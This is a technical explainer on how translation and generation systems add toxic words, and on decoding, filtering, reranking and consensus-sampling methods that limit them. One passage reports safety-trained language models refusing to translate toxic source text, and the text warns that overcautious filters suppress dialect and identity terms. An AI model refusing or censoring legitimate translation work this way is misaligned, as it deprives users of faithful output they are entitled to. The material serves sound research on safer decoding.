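Costa-jussà and colleagues measured how much the translation of a description changed when only the noun next to it changed, for example from "parent" to "kid". Where the translation was unstable and the source contributed little to it, 0.60% of the translations of the descriptions were toxic, twice the overall rate of 0.30%.

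So insults appear more often where the model is unsure how to translate a word. If its samples for a single sentence vary in the same way, the clean ones will also differ from each other, which makes it easier for a toxic candidate to be chosen. In the example above, lowering the utility between clean samples from 0.70 to 0.65 reduces the share of toxic samples required for this from 22% to 12.5%.

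### One offensive word

The toxic candidates in these examples are mostly good translations with one bad word. Suppose ten samples translate "I'm a stocky girl" and differ only in the adjective. The table gives each version in English. In the third column, the utility is the share of words in common, so two of these five-word sentences with different adjectives score 0.8. In the last column, the utility function treats the clean adjectives as near-synonyms, so two sentences with different clean adjectives score 0.95.

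| Translation | Samples | Average, word overlap | Average, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am a *stupid* girl | 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| I am a *sturdy* girl | 2 | 0.84 | 0.915 |
| I am a *solid* girl | 2 | 0.84 | 0.915 |
| I am a *thickset* girl | 1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| I am a *heavy* girl | 1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| I am a *strong* girl | 1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

With word overlap, the insult wins because the seven clean samples split their support among five adjectives. A clean paraphrase such as "I have a sturdy build" would score even lower, since it shares only two or three words with each of the others. With a utility function that recognises synonyms, the clean samples support each other and the insult loses, even without a special penalty for insults, because the function treats "sturdy" as closer to "solid" than to "stupid".

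Learned metrics are better than word overlap at recognising synonyms, but how much they penalise an insult is unknown. Nobody seems to have published a test that inserts toxic words into translations and measures the drop in score. Amrhein and Sennrich tested COMET's sensitivity to changed numbers, names and nouns, but don't claim to have covered every weakness.

The closest evidence comes from *DEMETR* (2022), which tests metrics on translations with planted errors. One such error is a plausible extra word that changes the meaning, and an insult placed before a noun would often fit that description. On a scale that makes different metrics comparable, adding such a word lowered scores by only 0.032 to 0.12. Swapping in a different translation or shuffling the words lowered them by 0.44 to 2.20, except for one early quality-estimation metric, COMET-QE. COMET and BERTScore also penalised a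 repeated word more than an added word that critically changed the meaning. Metrics may penalise offensive words more than other added words, so these figures are only a rough guide. The metrics tested also date from 2022 or earlier.

We can repeat the earlier calculation with insults instead of wrong digits. If COMET penalised an insult as much as a changed noun, a toxic translation would outscore an otherwise equally good translation with different wording about 5% of the time. If it penalised the insult only as much as a changed name, this would happen about 31% of the time.

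The toxic candidate is much less likely to be chosen from a large set, because it has to outscore every clean candidate. With 99 equally good clean candidates and the smaller penalty, it would come first only about 0.15% of the time, compared with 1% without a penalty. A lone toxic candidate is therefore rarely chosen unless something else raises its score.

Literal wording might raise a toxic candidate's score. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) compared metric scores with human ratings for translations of social media posts. Human scores averaged 2.326 for translations without errors and 0.287 for those with severe errors. But CometKiwi's average score was higher for translations with severe errors, at 0.569 compared with 0.532 for those without errors, and xCOMET and BERTScore scores were 31% and 9% higher. The paper attributes this to word-for-word translation of slang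 and cultural references, which typically causes the severe errors but stays close to the source, so metrics rate it as accurate.

These are averages over groups of translations, so they don't show how a metric would rank two versions of the same post. The errors were also cultural misunderstandings in general, not specifically toxicity. But a cultural misunderstanding can produce toxic text. If someone greets a friend as "dog", a literal translation could be an insult in some languages, and a metric that rewards literal translation might score it higher than the correct one.

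A translation system's overall quality doesn't predict its risk of adding toxicity. Across the languages in the HolisticBias test, the correlation between the rate of added toxicity and the chrF score was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.12. The chrF scores came from a different set of sentences because HolisticBias had no reference translations. Outside translation, a reward model trained for harmlessness may penalise insults more reliably than a translation metric does.

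### When the clean translation is wrong

We can't tell from the toxicity of the output alone whether the decoder made a mistake. If a witness statement quotes a threat, the translation should contain the threat, and a clean version would be an error, possibly a serious one. Some researchers use "added toxicity" for toxicity that the source lacks, and "deviation in toxicity" for errors in both directions.

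*Omnilingual MT* deals with this by comparing the output with the source. A classifier gives the source and the translation raw toxicity scores, $z_{\text{src}}$ and $z_{\text{tgt}}$. Because the classifier may give systematically higher scores in some languages, the method subtracts the average score $\mu$ for non-toxic sentences in each language:

$$\Delta = (z_{\text{tgt}} - \mu_{\text{tgt}}) - (z_{\text{src}} - \mu_{\text{src}})$$

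It flags a translation if $\Delta$ is above a threshold and the classifier puts the probability that the translation is toxic above 20%. When an insult is translated faithfully, the source and the translation both score high, so $\Delta$ is close to zero. The developers set the $\Delta$ threshold so that about 5% of ordinary sentence pairs in BOUQuET would exceed it. Some of the flagged translations in the results above may therefore be false alarms, although the 20% condition removes many of them.

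MBR decoding with an overlap score compares the samples only with each other, so it can't distinguish an insult that the model added from one that was in the source. COMET and the quality-estimation metrics do receive the source sentence, but this helps only if an added insult lowers their scores enough to change which candidate is chosen.

Clustering can also remove toxic text that a faithful output would keep. Suppose the source contains a slur, and some of the samples replace it with the same bland word while the rest keep it. If the utility is 0.95 between two bland samples, 0.70 between two faithful ones, and 0.60 between a bland sample and a faithful one, the decoder removes the slur once bland samples make up more than 22% of the total.

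Refusals can form a cluster too. According to *Translate, then Detect* (2025), language models with safety training sometimes decline to translate toxic text. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so they might have a utility of, for example, 0.95 against each other but only 0.05 against a real translation. If translations had a utility of 0.70 against each other, the decoder would output a refusal once refusals made up more than about 42% of the samples. Further training on translation data seems to solve this problem. After this training, a Llama model produced valid translations for every refused example that human annotators checked.

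Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues correct a toxic translation only when their detector finds nothing toxic in the source. This protects faithful translations, but they point out that it misses cases where a toxic source becomes more toxic in translation. It also depends on what the detector counts as toxic. HolisticBias includes sentences with "I hate" followed by a group of people, and translations of these sentences were among the most likely to be flagged. The English sentences express hatred without using any word on the toxic list, so a word-list detector finds nothing toxic in the source. If the translation expresses the same hatred with a listed word, the detector counts it as added toxicity.

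## Does filtering out toxic candidates solve the problem?

Filtering solves part of the problem. It removes toxic candidates that a classifier recognises, but it misses others and can delete correct text. A program can remove toxic candidates before selection, lower their scores during selection, or change how the model generates text so that fewer of them arise. The experiments below used beam search, ordinary sampling or reranking, so any conclusion about MBR decoding is an inference from them.

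Let $t(h)$ be a classifier's toxicity score for candidate $h$, from 0 to 1, and let $\bar{u}(h)$ be the candidate's average utility against the pseudo-references. A filter with threshold $\tau$ outputs

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H},\; t(h) \le \tau} \bar{u}(h),$$

while a penalty with weight $\lambda$ outputs

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\bar{u}(h) - \lambda\, t(h)\right].$$

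In the earlier example with 30% toxic samples, a toxic candidate had an average utility of 0.705 and a clean one 0.670. Suppose the classifier gives them toxicity scores of 0.90 and 0.05. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes the toxic candidate, however high its utility. A penalty reverses the order only if its weight $\lambda$ is above $0.035/0.85$, or about 0.04. The weight needed depends on the gap between the utilities, so a developer who changes the utility function has to set the weight again.

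A penalty also affects the choice among harmless candidates. Suppose a correct translation contains the word "lesbian" and gets a toxicity score of 0.25, while a vaguer one that omits the word gets 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the correct translation is chosen only if its utility is more than 0.10 higher. The filter would keep both, and the choice between them would depend only on utility.

### When every candidate is toxic

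If the filter removes every candidate, the program can draw more samples, output nothing, or output the least toxic candidate. If the model writes a clean text 5% of the time, 100 more samples have a 99.4% chance of including at least one. If that rate is only 0.1%, the chance is about 10%.

With a toxicity penalty, the program always outputs one of the candidates. If all the candidates have the same toxicity score, the penalty lowers them equally, and the program outputs the one with the highest utility, as it would without a penalty. With a very large $\lambda$, the program outputs the least toxic candidate even if it is a bad translation.

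The best of these options depends on the use. A website that translates product reviews can leave one untranslated, but a patient talking to a doctor may need even a flawed translation, preferably with a warning.

### Filtering the pseudo-references

Removing toxic texts only from the candidates isn't enough, because they can still influence the choice as pseudo-references. Suppose 40% of the samples for "I'm a stocky girl" call the girl stupid. The filter removes those, but it keeps a candidate that calls her "slow", which the classifier doesn't recognise as an insult. With a utility function that responds to meaning, the scores might be:

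| Candidate | Against toxic references | Against clean references | Average, all references | Average, clean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am a slow girl | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| I am a sturdy girl | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

"Slow" wins if the toxic texts remain among the pseudo-references, and "sturdy" wins if the program removes them. The classifier doesn't need to find them all. In this example, "slow" wins only when toxic texts make up more than 25% of the pseudo-references, so removing more than half of the 40 toxic texts in the 100 samples is enough. Cutting the pseudo-references from 100 to 60 makes the average noisier, but its standard error rises by only 29%.

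The program should also check the source first, because a faithful translation of an insult has to keep it.

### What gets past the filter

Suppose 2% of the samples are toxic and the filter misses 10% of toxic texts. Each sample then has a 0.2% chance of being toxic and getting through, so the chance that at least one of 100 does is

$$1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 0.18.$$

That is much better than the 87% chance without a filter, and a single survivor would seldom have the highest average utility.

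But a filter with the same error rate can be nearly useless for a sentence that the model almost always translates offensively. If all 100 candidates are toxic and the filter misses each with a probability of 10%, about ten get through, and the program has to choose one of them. Some candidates almost always remain, so a rule to resample or abstain when none do would hardly ever apply. It would be safer to distrust the remaining candidates too when the filter removes a large share, such as 90 of 100 translations of a harmless sentence.

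Real detectors can miss far more than 10% of toxic text. *Seamless* (2023), a report on Meta's speech translation systems, compares two detectors on recorded speech that native speakers had labelled. ETOX, the word-list method from the HolisticBias study, found on average 19% of the toxic utterances in 19 languages, and only 15% of its flags were correct. MuTox, a trained classifier, found 55% when about a third of its flags were correct. If the detector in the example above caught 55% of toxic candidates, the chance that a toxic candidate survives would rise from 18% to about 60%.

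Both detectors worked from automatic transcripts, which contain errors, and the labels covered threats and hate speech as well as swear words. A filter for plain insults in written translations would probably do better.

### Searching again without the toxic word

MinTox, the method of Costa-jussà and colleagues for correcting added toxicity, changes the search instead of filtering a set of candidates:

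1. The system translates the sentence by ordinary beam search, keeping five partial texts at a time.
2. A word list checks the translation. If it finds no toxic word, the program outputs the translation.
3. If it does find one, the list checks the source. If the source is toxic too, the program outputs the translation unchanged.
4. Otherwise the program repeats the search and rejects any partial translation that contains the toxic word.

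An earlier method also uses beam search with five partial texts but intervenes while the translation is still incomplete. García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023), in *ReSeTOX*, adjust the model's attention keys and values, which are stored vectors through which earlier words influence the next one. When a classifier finds toxicity in a partial translation, the program changes these vectors by one step of gradient descent on

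$$L = \alpha L_{\text{toxicity}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{faithfulness}}.$$

The toxicity term falls as the model gives more probability to next words that the classifier considers harmless. The faithfulness term rises as the probabilities move away from their original values, which discourages the model from drifting from the source. The program then scores the continuations again. In tests on translations with added toxicity in 164 languages, this method reduced the toxicity by 57% on average.

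Costa-jussà and colleagues compared the two methods using NLLB, the translation model from the HolisticBias study, in a version with 600 million parameters. FLORES is a set of general sentences:

| System | Flagged, HolisticBias | Flagged, FLORES | BLEU, FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 0.407% | 0.592% | 17.96 |
| NLLB with ReSeTOX | 0.232% | 0.585% | 16.59 |
| NLLB with MinTox | 0.030% | 0.033% | 17.29 |

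MinTox removed 92% of the flags on HolisticBias and 94% on FLORES. The FLORES figure is less impressive than it looks because García Gilabert and colleagues found no real added toxicity when they examined the flagged translations in six languages. Many of the translations MinTox changed may therefore have been harmless, which could explain part of the drop in BLEU.

The same word list both triggered MinTox and measured its success, so the count of flagged translations was almost bound to fall. A manual check, this time of a speech translation system, gives better evidence. Native speakers examined the HolisticBias translations that the list had originally flagged. In Spanish, the number that were actually toxic fell from 826 to 76, 17 of which the list no longer detected. In Catalan, it fell from 231 to 22. The reduction is therefore real for listed words, but the check didn't cover translations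 with insults that the list had missed from the start.

In 18 of the remaining Catalan cases, the toxic word was "porqueria" (filth). The program had banned the token sequence "por", "quer", "ia", but the model produced the same word as "por", "qu", "eria". Banning every possible split of the word into tokens would fix this.

Some of the replacements were worse than you would expect from the count. For "a hunky grandma", the system first wrote the Catalan word for "idiot". With that word banned, it wrote "burra", which wasn't on the list and literally means "female donkey" but also means "stupid". In a Russian example, it repeated an insult in a grammatical case that the list didn't include. It first translated "hearing-impaired girl" with an obscene description, and then as a girl "of the herring". Banning a word moves the search to the next most probable text, which may be a correct translation,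 nonsense or another insult.

A sampling decoder could use this idea as a fallback. It would discard flagged samples and, if too few remained, draw new ones with the flagged words banned. The new samples would serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, so the ban would keep those words out of both sets.

### A second detector finds little improvement

*Seamless* reports what happened when Meta used MinTox in a newer speech translation system. Its developers had already removed training examples in which only the source or only the translation was toxic. They measured added toxicity in the translated text with ETOX, the detector that MinTox relies on, and with MuTox:

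| Test | ETOX, before | ETOX, with MinTox | MuTox, before | MuTox, with MinTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleurs, into English | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.27% | 0.25% |
| Fleurs, from English | 0.37% | 0.08% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| HolisticBias | 0.10% | 0.02% | 2.84% | 2.81% |

Added toxicity fell by about 80% as measured by ETOX but by no more than 7% as measured by MuTox. As with translation metrics, the improvement was much larger on the measure used to choose the text.

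MuTox flagged far more HolisticBias translations than ETOX did, though the comparison is rough because the two detectors' averages cover different languages. Removing a few listed words could hardly change MuTox's total. We can't tell how many of the extra flags were correct. If most were, MinTox leaves nearly all added toxicity in place, but if most were false alarms, MinTox may work well and MuTox is a poor measure of its performance.

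The tests of ReSeTOX also used two detectors, and the result was more encouraging. When a trained classifier called Detoxify guided the search in six languages, the other detector, ETOX, flagged 74% fewer translations. However, García Gilabert and colleagues tested only translations in which ETOX had already found a toxic word. Another detector can easily recognise such words, so the two would agree more often than on a random selection of translations.

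### Steering each word

Open-ended generation usually has no source text to compare with, but a program can still steer the model away from toxic words as it writes. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) used a small reward model to score each of the 20 most probable next tokens. The program multiplied each token's probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the token's reward between 0 and 1, then sampled from the adjusted probabilities.

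They generated 25 continuations for each of about 10,000 non-toxic prompts and recorded how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. That rate is also the chance that a set of 25 candidates would contain toxic text. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so higher values suggest less fluent writing.

| Model | $\beta$ | At least one of 25 toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
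| GPT-2 Large | none | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 20 | 4.2% | 12.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | none | 21.5% | 10.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | 100 | 8.1% | 12.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | 500 | 1.9% | 28.6 |

Moderate steering made toxic text much rarer with little loss of fluency. Strong steering harmed fluency and made the texts more repetitive, which would give an MBR decoder less variety to choose from. Deng and Raffel suspect that steering worked less well on LLaMA because LLaMA and the reward model split text into tokens differently. These are old models without safety training, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current chatbots produce toxic text.

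### Reranking by toxicity

In a newer paper, *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) had the program choose among eight complete answers to each prompt, drawn from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Detoxify scored each answer in six categories, such as insults and threats, and the program picked the one closest to a target estimated for the individual user. The researchers then used a different classifier, the Perspective API, to measure the average difference in toxicity between the chosen answer and the one the user had rated highest.

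On 200 prompts, with three runs each, the better version of reranking reduced this difference by 31% compared with the model's ordinary answers. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt reduced it by 47%, but mostly by making the answers milder for everyone. The added text also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test.

The program may prefer a more toxic answer to a milder one for some users, because a user whose estimated sensitivity is at the 10th percentile gets a target at the 90th percentile of toxicity. The sensitivity estimate is the average toxicity of the answers the user has rated, with disliked answers counting more. If a user disliked every answer equally, the estimate would reflect only how toxic those answers happened to be. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may partly reflect which answers users saw and the classifier's errors.

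One of their examples also shows how a toxicity score can reward the wrong thing. When asked how many people it would kill, the unmodified model began its answer with the statement that killing even one human being is always wrong. The reranker instead chose an answer that began "I love everything about humanity". The sentence about killing condemns violence, but its vocabulary probably raised its toxicity score.

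### Biases of the filter

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, so it can learn the labellers' biases. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that methods for reducing toxicity made language models worse at handling this dialect and text that mentions minority groups. They traced the problem to misleading correlations in the toxicity datasets. For example, if many abusive comments in a dataset mention gay people, a classifier can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse.

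In 2026, Diaconescu and colleagues still listed sensitivity to dialect, identity terms and context among the known limitations of toxicity classifiers. They didn't measure these biases, so their paper doesn't show whether current classifiers are better than earlier ones. They warn that an overcautious system could suppress dialect, words that a group has reclaimed, and replies that object to abuse.

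Word lists make more obvious mistakes. In Spanish, ETOX flagged "vegas", which is never toxic, and the word for "apes" in harmless sentences. In languages written without spaces between words, the program has to split the text itself and can mistake part of an ordinary word for an insult.

Random false alarms do little damage to a decoder, because a filter that wrongly removes 5% of clean candidates still leaves 95 out of 100. They do much more damage when they all concern the same word. Suppose 95 of 100 samples correctly translate a sentence about a lesbian couple, and the other five say only "a couple". A filter that flags the word "lesbian" removes all 95 correct translations. If it also filters the pseudo-references, the five remaining translations agree with each other perfectly, so the loss can't be detected from the average utility.

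The effect would be particularly hard to notice because the output would look harmless, but an audit with paired sentences, like the one for gender bias, could reveal it.

### Agreement between models

A different approach needs no toxicity classifier. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models and accept only texts that enough of them could plausibly have written. A user supplies $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The program picks a model at random, draws a text $y$ from it, and accepts the text with probability

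$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)}.$$

Here $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to the text $y$, and $p_{(1)}(y), \dots, p_{(s)}(y)$ are the $s$ smallest of these probabilities. If the program rejects the text, it tries again, up to $R$ times, and then abstains.

Suppose there are three models and two are safe. If a text has probabilities of 0.0008, 0.0009 and 0.0010 under the three models, the program accepts it 94% of the time. It accepts an insulting text with probabilities of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.01 only 0.45% of the time, because one model is far more likely to write it than the other two.

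Kalai and colleagues prove that if the program makes at most $R$ attempts, its chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. If two of three models each write toxic text 0.1% of the time and the third always does, a program that makes up to four attempts will output toxic text at most 0.4% of the time. Picking one of the models at random would produce toxic text about a third of the time.

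The drawback is abstention, which happens with probability $(1-Z)^R$, where $R$ is the number of attempts and $Z$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. $Z$ depends on how much the safe models overlap, measured by summing the smaller of their two probabilities over every possible text. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, four attempts guarantee only that the abstention rate is at most 66%. Bringing this limit below 1% takes 44 attempts, which raises the limit on toxic output to 4.4%.

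For long texts, the overlap between ordinary language models may be tiny, because each model spreads its probability over different wordings. The method works much better for short answers that can be worded in only a few ways. The program also needs the exact probability each model gives to a text, which many commercial services don't provide.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on images with hidden messages, not on toxic text. In the image test, two sources were ordinary and one hid a credit card number in each image. Across 30 prompts, the method returned none of the altered images, and with four attempts it never abstained. But the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could also still be as high as 12%.

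*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports much more frequent abstention, at 72%, in simulations where a minority of models were unsafe. It proposes a variant that never abstains, because it outputs one of the rejected texts when all attempts fail. This variant returned an answer from a safe model 83% of the time, compared with 20% for the original method, but the 20% counts every abstention as a failure. Of the answers the original method did return, about 72% came from safe models.

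The variant's safety guarantee assumes that the program almost never has to fall back on a rejected text. But the probability of falling back has the same formula as the probability of abstaining in the original method, so in these simulations the fallback would have supplied most of the answers. The simulations also counted any answer from a safe model as safe, without checking the text.

Like an ensemble of metrics, a group of models can't catch an error that all its members share. If three translation systems learned from similar data and all tend to translate "queer" as a slur, the slur has a high probability under each of them, so the program accepts it. If only two of the three do so, the guarantee doesn't apply, because it assumes two safe models for that sentence. Abstention could also affect some users more than others. The models may disagree most about rare words for groups of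 people, so the program would more often refuse to translate sentences about those groups.
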